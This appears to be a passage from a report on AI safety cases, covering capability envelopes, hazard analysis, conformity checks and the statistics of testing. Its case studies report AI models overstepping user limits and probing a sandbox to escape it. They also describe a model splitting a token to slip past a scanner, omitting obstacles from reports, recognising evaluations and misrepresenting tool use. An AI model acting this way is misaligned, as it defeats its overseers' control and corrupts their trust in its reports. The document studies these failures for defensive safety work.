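Many critics would say that none of these methods can work, because evaluations can show that a model is able to do a task but cannot establish upper limits. When a model fails a task, the tester learns only that it failed with that prompt, those tools and that amount of effort.

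In OpenAI's experiment, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of an ARC-AGI-3 game with the two settings turned on. No frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. The settings didn't change the model's weights, so it had been capable of this all along, and the failures had come from the test.

A model might also do worse on a test on purpose. According to its system card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated. This makes a poor result harder to interpret, though it does not prove that the model hid any abilities. A poor result is even weaker evidence about a system that does not exist yet, because the test was run on a different model.

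One reply is that a safety case needs a low enough probability, not certainty. If a model fails all of 300 independent attempts at a task, we can be 95 per cent confident that its success rate in that setting is below about 1 per cent. The usual rule of thumb estimates this upper bound as three divided by the number of attempts. The bound is helpful if people will rarely attempt the task, but a million attempts at a 1 per cent success rate would produce 10,000 successes. It also does not cover users with better tools or a model that performs below its ability in testing.

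A developer can also test abilities that the dangerous task requires. A model that cannot exploit a known weakness in a program, even when shown the faulty line, is unlikely to find and exploit a new one without help. Failure on this easier task is better evidence than failure on the dangerous task because it leaves a wider gap between what the model can do and what would cause harm. The argument holds only if there is no other route to the same harm.

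Finally, the developer could assume that the model is capable of the harm and rely on restrictions and monitoring. This only partly avoids having to prove an inability, because the developer must still show that the model can't get past the safeguards.

The objection seems right about any claim that a test result is itself an upper bound on capability. The replies are reasonably good when a model fails even the easy parts of a dangerous task by a wide margin, despite strong elicitation. They become much weaker as the model approaches the dangerous level, so a developer that relies on a model's inability today should expect to need a different argument for a later model.

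### A more capable model that behaved worse

The methods so far estimate what a model can do, not how it tends to behave, and a model can improve in one while getting worse in the other. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI cancelled, was better than GPT-6 Astra at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set. It was less likely to stop before a task was finished, a fault OpenAI calls "model laziness", but it also sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it was difficult to balance persistence and restraint.

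Earlier results had suggested the opposite. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none, though GPT-6.1 may have done badly on different tests.

An envelope that bounds only the properties a developer chooses might not have excluded GPT-6.1. OpenAI hoped to train later GPT-6 models from the same base model, according to the Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, and had not yet investigated the cause of the regression when it cancelled the release. If further training can produce an acceptable model from that base, two systems with the same architecture and pre-training can differ in whether they are fit for release. The developer would also have to set limits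 on the model's tendencies, such as how often it may exceed its authority, and test the final system against them.

A developer can also make its advance argument less dependent on good behaviour by assuming that the system will misbehave at every opportunity. A rate of 100 per cent is the only upper bound on a bad tendency that needs no evidence. Suppose an agent will face 10,000 difficult tasks a month, and the safeguards will miss one in 1,000 attempts to exceed its authority. If the agent makes such an attempt on 48 per cent of those tasks, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the test, about five attempts a month will get through. If it does so on every task, ten will. Assuming the worst roughly doubles the estimate, which a developer might well accept to avoid having to predict the model's behaviour.

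The overestimate is much larger for a model that behaves well. If it exceeded its authority on only 1 per cent of those tasks, the true figure would be one incident every ten months, a hundredth of the estimate. The calculation also assumes that the safeguards miss the same share whatever the model is like. A model better at avoiding detection would raise that share, so the developer also needs a cautious estimate of how much monitoring misses.

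It is also unsafe to combine all of a model's tendencies into one alignment score. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). According to its system card, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. An average could hide that change, which may be the most important one for a company that relies on the model's reports.

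### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

OpenAI has proposed that the industry base its limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that Pachocki published the idea on 22 November 2026, and that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, developed it further on 30 November.

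A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each token, it gives every possible continuation a probability. Log-perplexity is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower figure means better predictions. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, its published figures correspond to these typical probabilities (geometric averages):

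| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A more recent model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Further abilities that he cannot predict |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a level they will not exceed until they can better understand and monitor their models. One possible milestone would be a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitoring. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman add that developers should use perplexity alongside other evaluations, and that passing the first threshold should depend on how well people can monitor the model, though neither post sets a first limit.

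Although developers learn a model's perplexity only by measuring it, they can keep it within a limit set in advance by measuring it during training and stopping before it falls to that limit. They can also predict it fairly well from smaller training runs. Unlike a cap on computation, a limit on perplexity does not become looser when training becomes more efficient.

The most serious weakness of a limit on perplexity, which Pachocki acknowledges, is that it misses improvements made after pre-training. Teaching a model to reason step by step greatly increases what it can do without lowering its perplexity. The blogger thezvi notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although a change in how the models divide text into tokens may have distorted the comparison. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's perplexity in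 2023 might have allowed nearly all the progress that followed until late 2025.

Pachocki regards later training mainly as a way of drawing out abilities that pre-training has already created. If he is right, a limit on perplexity restricts how much there is to draw out. But using that limit to bound capability requires knowing the most that any future method could get from a model with that perplexity, and GPT-4's perplexity gave no indication of what reasoning methods would later achieve. The limit would need to be combined with limits on post-training and with tests that use strong elicitation.

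Log-perplexity is also a difficult scale for setting margins. Because some text is unpredictable, it has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where that floor is. Pachocki expects that as models approach it, smaller improvements in perplexity will correspond to larger gains in intelligence. A margin of 0.02 might then be ample at a log-perplexity of 0.90 but much too small at 0.70.

Companies would also have trouble comparing their figures, because they use different test data and divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model's tokens average four bytes and its log-perplexity is 0.8, while another's average three bytes and its log-perplexity is 0.6. Both models have the same log-perplexity per byte, 0.2, although the second model's figure looks better. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested measuring it per byte. Microsoft could report a directly comparable 0.819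 for one of its own models because it divides text the same way as OpenAI and had access to OpenAI's test data.

That data comes from OpenAI's internal code, and outsiders cannot verify the company's figures, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by Infocom. A safety reviewer would need access like Microsoft's and evidence that the model was not trained on the test data, since a model that had memorised the answers would appear to have crossed a limit it had not reached.

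## How can one tell whether the envelope leaves something out?

A developer can choose a cautious bounding value for every parameter on its list and still underestimate the risk if something is missing from the list. An envelope is complete if it omits no relevant candidate, parameter or hazard. Nobody can prove that an AI system's envelope is complete, but there are several ways to look for omissions.

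For the AI agent that will maintain customers' servers, the company's envelope could leave out:

- **A candidate.** The envelope covers three models. The engineers later choose a fourth, which takes more actions a month than the envelope allows.
- **A parameter.** The envelope doesn't mention whether copies of the agent can send each other messages. If they can, a mistake by one copy can spread to the rest.
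- **A hazard or interaction.** The envelope allows the agent to edit code, and the assessors have estimated how often a bad edit would bring down a server. They haven't considered that the agent can also edit the tests that are supposed to catch its bad edits.

The conformity check should catch the fourth model, but not the messages or the edited tests.

### Why wider limits do not help

Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of an accident by working out the ways it could happen and how likely each one is. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes three reasons why such an estimate may be wrong. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about a number, such as how often a pump fails. Model uncertainty is doubt about how to represent something, such as how the seals on a coolant pump behave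 when they lose their cooling. Completeness uncertainty is doubt about risks that the estimate leaves out.

Engineers can express doubt about a number as a range, and can try several models to see whether the answer changes. If they know they have left something out, such as earthquakes, they can add it or use a cautious calculation to show that it would contribute little to the risk. They can't do this for failures nobody has thought of, so for those the NRC relies on safety margins, several layers of protection, and monitoring the plant in operation.

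Making estimates more cautious may not compensate for a cause of failure that the developer has left out. Suppose the known causes produce between 0.1 and 0.4 serious incidents a month, and the assessors double the upper figure to 0.8. If messages between copies of the agent cause another 1.5 incidents a month, the true total is between 1.6 and 1.9. Widening the limits on the listed parameters could make things worse, because more designs would pass the conformity check while the assessors still knew nothing about the messages.

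A large enough safety factor would cover the extra incidents, but the assessors would need some idea of how much risk the unknown causes add. Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, argue that risk assessments systematically underestimate the chance of an accident because they include only known causes, which may be a small fraction of the total for a new system. Everett and Dezfuli propose a statistical correction, but any such correction needs evidence from comparable systems, and AI developers have much less of it than the nuclear or space industries.

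### What a structured search can find

The chemical industry's usual method for finding hazards is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team goes through a plant section by section and uses standard prompts, such as "late", "wrong" or "absent", to ask what would happen if something departed from the design. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that for AI the prompts may have to include "is a lie" and "is biased". A HAZOP makes the team consider every part on the plant drawing, but they may still miss a hazard that involves something outside the drawing or that no prompt brings to mind.

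Other methods look at how the parts of a system affect each other, including the people. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied three of them to an AI agent that writes code inside a frontier AI company:

| Method | What the analysts asked | One thing they found |
|---|---|---|
| Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) | Are the published plans for controlling the system complete? | The plans name someone who can expand a deployment, but nobody who can cut it back |
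| Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) | Which control actions could be unsafe? | Staff may shut the agent down too late because the alert or the decision is slow |
| Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) | Could ordinary variation in the work cause harm even if every control works as designed? | The agent's own code may gradually become the standard for judging its later code |

These hazards arise from the whole arrangement, so a test of the model alone would not reveal them. The FRAM analysis also found that if the company replaces the model, its monitoring may still be set up for the old one. While the design is unsettled, a safeguard that worked well for one candidate model may therefore work badly for another.

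Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents about a generic company and did not confirm that these problems occur in practice. They expect other analysts would find a different set of hazards, and describe their own results as candidates for further investigation. FRAM also assumes that nobody deliberately works against the controls, which is a serious limitation for an AI system that might try to evade monitoring.

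Choosing a better method helps to some extent. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared STPA with two older methods. Fault tree analysis traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it, and failure mode and effects analysis identifies how each component could fail. On average, participants who used STPA were 21 per cent more effective than those who used fault trees and 12 per cent more effective than those who used failure mode analysis. They also took 28 minutes longer than the fault tree group. But finding more hazards than another method does not show how many remain.

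*Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards* (Park, Pasman and Rogers, 2018) reports that studies of chemical plant incidents commonly find that the earlier hazard analysis had identified only half of the important scenarios. This figure probably exaggerates how much these analyses miss, because engineers try to prevent the accidents they foresee, so the ones that still happen are more likely to be ones they overlooked. Even so, many of these teams were studying familiar equipment with detailed drawings, and a team studying an AI system that does not exist yet has less information.

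### Looking for reasons the argument might fail

Another approach is to look for reasons the safety case might be wrong, which safety engineers call defeaters. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a drone can fly safely in the current wind, where a defeater is that there may be unexpected turbulence higher up. For the purchasing agent with a daily limit at its bank, a defeater is that it could open an account elsewhere.

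*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends that the team next gather evidence to refute the defeater. If the team can't refute it, it has to change the argument or the system, and it records any doubts it decides to accept. The safety case is incomplete until the team has dealt with every defeater in one of these ways. But the team can only deal with defeaters that somebody has raised, so a short list may mean that the argument is strong or that nobody looked very hard.

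*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, 2025) finds that people search for defeaters without much structure, and it sorts real examples into seven broad categories. Reviewers could use such categories as a checklist to avoid forgetting familiar kinds of problems, though the checklist would be less useful for new kinds.

Gohar and colleagues also recommend recording which version of the system each defeater concerns, which is especially important when the design is still open. Suppose a reviewer worries that an agent could copy itself to an outside server, and the team dismisses the worry because the agent has no internet access. If the developer later chooses a candidate with internet access, someone needs to notice that the worry is valid again.

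Written dissent can reveal hazards that somebody already suspects, as one Boeing engineer suspected the danger of MCAS's single sensor. Gohar and colleagues want the record to include rejected challenges and the replies to them, because rejected challenges can be as informative as accepted ones. A later reviewer could then check whether the reason for rejecting a challenge still holds. This works only if people are willing to disagree in writing, and it won't reveal hazards that nobody suspects.

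Reviewers from outside the company are less likely to share the team's assumptions. If two teams work separately, the overlap between their lists gives a rough idea of how many hazards both missed. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards, the other finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 60 per cent of the first team's hazards. If it found the same share of all hazards, there are 25 in total. Together the teams found 23, so about two are still missing.

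Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. For hazards, the estimate is likely to be too low, because some hazards are hard for anyone to find and two teams with similar training will tend to miss the same ones. So a large estimate of missing hazards is a good reason to keep looking, but a small one is weak evidence that the list is nearly complete.

### Testing an old envelope against newer systems

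*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) points out that it is difficult to tell whether a method finds every cause of a hazard. One way is to compare the causes that analysts predicted with what went wrong over the system's lifetime. Developers could similarly back-test an envelope they wrote some years ago by comparing it, unchanged, with the systems they have built since.

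Imagine that a company wrote an envelope and a list of hazards two years ago and has since built 12 AI agents:

| Result | Number of agents |
|---|---|
| Outside the envelope | 3 |
| Inside the envelope, with no serious failure of an unlisted kind | 6 |
| Inside the envelope, with a serious failure of an unlisted kind | 3 |

Three of the twelve designs that the company went on to build fell outside the envelope. This would have led to delay, but the conformity check would have caught all three. More worryingly, three of the nine agents that passed the check failed in ways the assessors had not considered. The company should look into each of these failures. It might find that one agent carried a mistake from one task to the next because it had a memory, which the envelope did not mention. The other two might have had a hazard that was missing from the list.

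Nine systems are too few for the company to conclude that a third of its future agents will have such a failure. If the nine are a fair sample, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7 to 70 per cent. Even if none of the nine had failed, the company could say with 95 per cent confidence only that the true rate was below 28 per cent.

The company will want to add memory and the missing hazards to its envelope. Checking the new version against the same 12 agents would prove little, as with OPG's revised envelope for Darlington. The company could instead revise the envelope using only the first year's agents and test it on the second year's.

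A back-test also misses omissions that have not caused noticeable trouble yet. An unlisted hazard may occur only once in ten years, or nobody may have recognised the damage. The next system may also differ more from these 12 than they did from each other. A back-test that finds omissions is therefore stronger evidence than one that finds none.

### The model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how assessors missed important behaviour in a model that the company had built to work on its own for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and OpenAI gave some of its staff limited access under monitoring. The model then behaved in ways that the existing evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access.

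In one case, the model was working on a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging system, but the competition's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Earlier models had given up at this point. This one spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to block outside access, and then posted its results on GitHub.

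In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting an access token, a kind of password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when needed, so the scanner never saw the whole token. Its stated purpose was to get around the scanner. OpenAI concluded that each step can look acceptable on its own even if nobody would approve the result.

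One interpretation is that the assessment omitted a parameter, the length of the task. OpenAI doesn't use the term "envelope", but it says that evaluations intended for models that do shorter tasks may miss this behaviour. An envelope that listed only the tools, permissions and network access could have had the same values for the old and new models. Suppose each attempt to escape from a sandbox has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of success. A model that stops after 10 attempts will escape about 1 per cent of the time, and one that makes 1,000 attempts about 63 per cent of the time.

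Task length can also change how a model behaves. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well during long tasks, and that training them to remember improved their behavior. The new model was also more persistent. A time limit would have given it fewer opportunities to look for a way out, but would not have removed its tendency to do so. An assessor would need to consider both task length and persistence.

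It is debatable whether these failures should have surprised anyone. Thezvi argues that they were classic alignment failures that people had been predicting for years. If so, the hazard was already known, but the tests did not cover it. OpenAI could then have treated it as nuclear engineers treat a known omission, and either tested longer tasks or assumed that the model would get out.

OpenAI turned the failures into new evaluations, improved the model's training, and added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When it replayed a small number of the original situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

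The replay is good evidence that OpenAI had made these particular failures less likely, but much weaker evidence about other kinds of failure. For the same reason, a revised envelope should not be tested on the systems that prompted the revision. According to thezvi, it is dangerous to keep patching the latest problem without dealing with the underlying one. OpenAI acknowledges that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

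### Can any list be complete?

It may be impossible to list all the hazards of a highly capable AI system. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that hazard analysis often builds on previous experience, which may be scarce for a system that does new things. A capable model can also look for whatever its designers forgot, as OpenAI's model did with the scanner. Feakins and colleagues also find it unclear which hazardous events developers should identify and who should decide.

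Other industries don't have complete lists either, but they have more experience of their systems in use, which can count as evidence against hazards that nobody has named. Bloomfield and Rushby's rule of thumb is that if a system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, and we know nothing else about it, there is about an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without one. If engineers also have strong reasons to believe that the design contains no faults, they can expect about 10,000 more hours. Developers of current AI do not understand the design well enough to have such reasons, and a system they have not yet built has no hours of use.

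The developer could try to avoid needing a complete list of dangerous designs by having the envelope state what the system may have and forbid everything else. If the envelope did not permit memory between tasks or messages between copies, for example, engineers would disable both. Anyone who wanted to add a feature would have to get it assessed first. Where possible, software would enforce these rules so that the developer would not have to rely on people remembering them.

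Permitting only what is listed works well for configurations that nobody considered. An engineer who finds a new tool six months later can't connect it to the agent, even if the assessors never thought to prohibit it. The rule is also much easier to check, since the reviewer only has to confirm that everything in the final system is on the list.

But the rule applies only to features that somebody thinks to compare with the list. If the list covers tools, permissions and network access, an agent that runs for a week instead of an hour can still match it, and the engineers may not realise that anything has changed. The developer could forbid every difference from the system it tested, however small, but that would fix the configuration again, and the argument would no longer let the developer keep its options open.

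We also learn little from a system's permissions about how it will use them. Suppose an agent may read customers' records and write replies to customers. It could put one customer's medical details in a reply to another. The developer can't forbid either ability, because the product needs both, and there will be no rule against this mistake unless someone has thought of it.

The list also tends to grow. Carlucci and colleagues warn that exceptions can accumulate over weeks and months, each reasonable when someone approves it. In the published plans they studied, nobody was clearly responsible for keeping the underlying policies up to date, and reviewers looked at individual changes instead of their combined effect. A developer that uses an envelope as a permission should therefore periodically reassess all the exceptions together. It also has to make sure the software enforces the list, since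 OpenAI's model found a way out of its sandbox in an hour.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend surrounding AI with simpler components, called guards, that engineers can understand and test thoroughly. A guard can prevent a harm without anyone knowing what would have caused it. If the bank blocks payments above $10,000, it stops a larger payment whether the agent misread an invoice or was deceived by a fraudster. But engineers need to define the harm precisely enough for the guard to detect it, which is easy for a payment and much harder for misleading advice or a subtle flaw in code.

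For harms that no guard can recognise, the developer can reduce the damage an unknown failure would do. It can begin with a few copies of the agent, give them only work that people can undo, and expand as it gains experience. That isn't enough for a system whose first serious failure could be an irreversible catastrophe, because the developer would have no chance to learn from it.

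## What must be checked once the final system is known?

After training the model and finalizing the software around it, the developer can compare the real system with the limits it set earlier. OPG could do most of this on paper for the reactor at Darlington, because a reactor's design figures largely determine its effect on the site. An AI developer must also run new tests on the trained model. The procedure below is illustrative and borrows from nuclear and aviation practice, since no AI developer appears to have published a conformity check of this kind.

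### Five steps

1. Record the exact configuration: the weights, the standing instructions, the tools and permissions, the agent software, the limits on time and computing, the safeguards and their settings, and the intended users.
2. Compare the record with every limit in the envelope, including those that nobody expects to cause trouble.
3. Confirm each assumption in the safety case. Some will concern the surroundings, such as how many people are available to review alerts.
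4. Repeat the tests most likely to reveal a difference between the final system and the systems that supplied the earlier evidence.
5. Accept the system, restrict it, reassess the parts that do not fit, or reject it.

The first step is easy to do badly because a product name does not identify a model. The supplier can change the weights and keep the name. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that after an undeclared change to the weights, or a change to a tool or to the software that runs the model, records of the old agent no longer represent the new one. The second step works only if the people doing it hear about late changes, and Boeing's handling of MCAS failed on this point.

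For the fourth step, the developer should start with tests whose results came close to a limit the first time, tests of anything that has changed, and tests it has so far run only on smaller or older models. It should also run a random selection of the other tests, in case it has misjudged what the changes affect.

### A system that meets some of its limits

Suppose the company has finished its server-maintenance agent. During development, the engineers added a tool that applies one change to all of a customer's servers at once. They also let tasks run for up to 12 hours because customers wanted overnight work.

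| Item | Limit in the envelope | Final system | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Within |
| Actions per month | 1,000,000 | 900,000 | Within |
| Tools | Terminal on one server; log reader | Both, plus the new tool | Outside |
| Longest task | 2 hours | 12 hours | Outside |
| Harmful actions not stopped | 20% | 15%, measured on tasks of up to 2 hours | Unknown for longer tasks |

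The training computation is well within its limit, but this has no bearing on either addition. The last row is the easiest to misread, because the company measured the safe-looking figure of 15 per cent under the old time limit. The monitoring may miss more when a harmful plan is spread over 12 hours of ordinary work.

The company also finds that it can no longer assume, as it did in the safety case, that a mistake would affect only one server. If a typical customer has 40 servers, and one in ten harmful actions now goes through the new tool and affects all of them, the average incident affects 4.9 servers (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 40). Even if the number of incidents stays within the old estimate, the damage could grow almost fivefold.

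The company therefore can't accept the agent as it is. It could bring the agent back within the limits by removing the new tool and stopping every task after two hours, but the restricted agent would also be a new configuration. If the engineers tuned the model for long tasks, stopping it after two hours might leave servers half updated, so the company has to test the restricted version before selling it.

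Meanwhile, the company can reassess the tool and the longer tasks as variances, using new evidence and the original tolerance. If the tests showed that the agent tried to switch off its monitoring even during short tasks, neither restriction would help, and the company should reject the system.

### When every figure matches

Even if the company removes both additions and every listed figure fits the envelope, the model could behave worse than the models in the original assessment, as GPT-6.1 Astra did compared with its predecessor. The company can discover this only after training the model. For example, the envelope might allow the agent to exceed its authority in at most one task in 10,000. The company can look up the amount of training computation in its records, but it has to estimate this rate from a sample of tasks.

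Records of an earlier agent can reduce the work. The company can put the new agent in each recorded situation and see whether it makes the same choices. But once the new agent does something different, the record no longer shows what would happen next. Zhao and colleagues recommend saving copies of the environment along the way, so that testers can restart the new agent from that point and run only the remainder. Testers have to plan for this when they make the original recordings.

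### What a clean test record proves

If a system fails in a proportion *p* of independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≈ *e*<sup>−*np*</sup>

When *np* equals 3, this comes to about 5 per cent. So if the true failure rate were above 3/*n*, a clean record would occur less than one time in twenty. This is the reasoning behind the rule of thumb that puts the 95 per cent upper bound at 3/*n*:

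| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million |

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026), who works at a security vendor's research lab, puts the exact requirement for 1 in 10,000 at 29,956 trials. Drug companies apply the same rule to side effects that never appeared in a clinical trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is, because the result is an upper bound, not an estimate.

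Even a bound of 1 in 10,000 may not be enough, because an agent that performs 10,000 tasks a month could still fail once a month. A single failure during testing raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the company would need about 47,000 trials to support the same claim. If the company fixes the fault instead, it changes the system, and the earlier clean trials were on a different version.

The rule requires independent trials, but test-writers often produce many variations of the same task. Suppose the 30,000 trials consist of 1,200 basic tasks with 25 variations each, and the correlation between results within each group is 0.1. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1, or 3.4. This gives the equivalent of about 8,800 independent trials and a bound of about 1 in 2,900. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model of the groups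 for the final figure.

What testers count as one trial also matters. If an expert sends a model 100 messages and adapts each to the last reply, Kaur counts one trial, because the expert would have to start over to get a second. In its report on Claude 2, for example, Anthropic used 328 harmful prompts, sampled five responses to each, and counted four prompts as failures. Readers can calculate a failure rate per prompt but not per response, though the rate per response is closer to what users experience.

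The tasks must also resemble the work the system will do. If only 300 of the 30,000 trials last longer than two hours, the failure rate on long tasks could still be as high as 1 in 100 even if no trial fails. If half of the customers' tasks are long, the overall failure rate could then be about 1 in 200. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the sets had little in common with ordinary use. They may still resemble what attackers do, which is what they were designed for.

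Running more trials does not help if the model can detect tests and behaves better as a result, because a clean record is then evidence only of its behaviour under test. Testers can look for signs of this in the model's reasoning, or make the tests harder to distinguish from real work.

A test that better distinguishes unsafe models from safe ones can be more informative than a longer test. Suppose a team of attackers would break an unsafe model 90 per cent of the time and an acceptably safe one 10 per cent of the time. If the team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. If the team would instead break the safe model 85 per cent of the time, a failure lowers the odds only to two-thirds of what they were. To estimate how often the team would break an unsafe model, developers need to try the attack on a model they know to be unsafe. Kaur finds that they often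 have such a model but almost never report the result.

### OpenAI's simulation of a release

OpenAI has tried to make its tests more like real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take conversations that users had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and lying about the use of a tool. They use the proportion of bad replies to forecast how often the released model will misbehave.

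The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases of OpenAI's reasoning models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The researchers removed identifying information and excluded users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They also excluded business accounts, programming products and conversations with attached files, so the results apply best to ordinary chat.

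The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team saw the results. The main analysis uses the second set, which could not have been adjusted to fit the results but was not registered before release.

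The team's best-known result compares how well two methods predicted whether a kind of forbidden content would become more or less common from one model to the next. The simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases (92 per cent), while one of OpenAI's usual tests, which reuses prompts that previously provoked misbehaviour, was right in 7 (54 per cent). The comparison includes only cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

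This is encouraging, but there are only 13 cases, and only four of them concern GPT-5.4. Three of the usual test's six errors involved extremist content. The test had found no such content in either model, so it predicted no change. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual test in 16.

Predicting the size of a rate was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's, although it usually did better on the rates that changed most.

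The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. They think the forecast was wrong mainly because the simulation used different software from ChatGPT. A developer doing a conformity check should therefore test the model in the software its customers will use.

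The simulation was much harder to recognise as a test than the conventional tests were. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classed 5.4 per cent of real conversations, 5.1 per cent of simulated ones and at least 98.9 per cent of conventional tests as tests.

The method is of little use for rare and severe harms. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10 per cent chance of including it. OpenAI therefore presents the method as an addition to red-teaming and other targeted tests.

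Old conversations also contain no examples of what a new tool makes possible. OpenAI has extended the method to coding agents by having a second model imitate their tools' responses, but this does not provide records of tasks that nobody has yet given an agent. The server company could use such a simulation to check that its agent still handles familiar work well, but it would learn much less about the new tool and the 12-hour tasks, which it most needs to test.

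### Reopening only part of the argument

A developer that changes its system every week can divide the safety case into modules, since it cannot rewrite the whole case each time. Each module supports one claim and lists what has to be true elsewhere for that claim to hold. After each change, the developer looks for the modules whose assumptions it affects, then for any other claims that rely on those modules.

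For the server agent, the modules might include:

| Claim | Main assumptions | Do the additions reopen it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model attempts at most 4 harmful actions per million | Tasks last up to 2 hours; the model has only the listed tools | Yes |
| Monitoring stops at least 80% of harmful actions | Tasks last up to 2 hours; every action passes through the monitor | Yes |
| The agent cannot reach payment systems | All tools use the agent's restricted account | Only if the new tool uses another account |
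| Outsiders cannot steal the weights | The weights stay in the company's data centre | No |

The company must also recalculate its original estimate of 0.8 serious incidents a month, because that estimate relied on the first two claims. It doesn't need to recheck the fourth claim.

The car industry has a version of this for components developed before the vehicle is known. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, calls such a component a "safety element out of context". For example, the supplier of a braking controller might assume that any car using it will warn the driver within a tenth of a second of a fault. The supplier designs and tests the controller under that assumption and tells the carmaker about it. The carmaker must check the assumption against the actual car. If the warning would take longer, somebody has to change the car or the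 controller, or show that the delay is safe.

Railways divide the work in a similar way. EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related electronic signalling systems, distinguishes three kinds of safety case. A generic product case might cover a device that counts axles to tell whether a section of track is empty. A generic application case covers a type of signalling system that uses such devices, and a specific application case covers the installation at a particular station. Engineers can reuse the two generic cases at another station, but they have to show that the new installation meets the conditions attached to those cases. If the device is reliable only up to a certain train speed, they cannot rely on its case for a line with faster trains.

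These are good precedents for a company that sells a finished model without knowing what its customers will build. They are less useful when the developer hasn't yet trained the model, because the braking controller and the axle counter already have settled designs that engineers can test. There is also less reason to expect a model to behave the same way in a new setting. The controller responds to a defined set of signals, whereas a model given a new tool may use it in ways its supplier never considered.

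### Letting software track the assumptions

If a safety case contains hundreds of assumptions, people will overlook some of them. In a 2026 conference paper, *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes storing each safety claim as a record that a computer can check. Each record lists the property, how the testers measured it, the result and the conditions under which it holds. It also links to the test logs and includes a cryptographic hash of the tested file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

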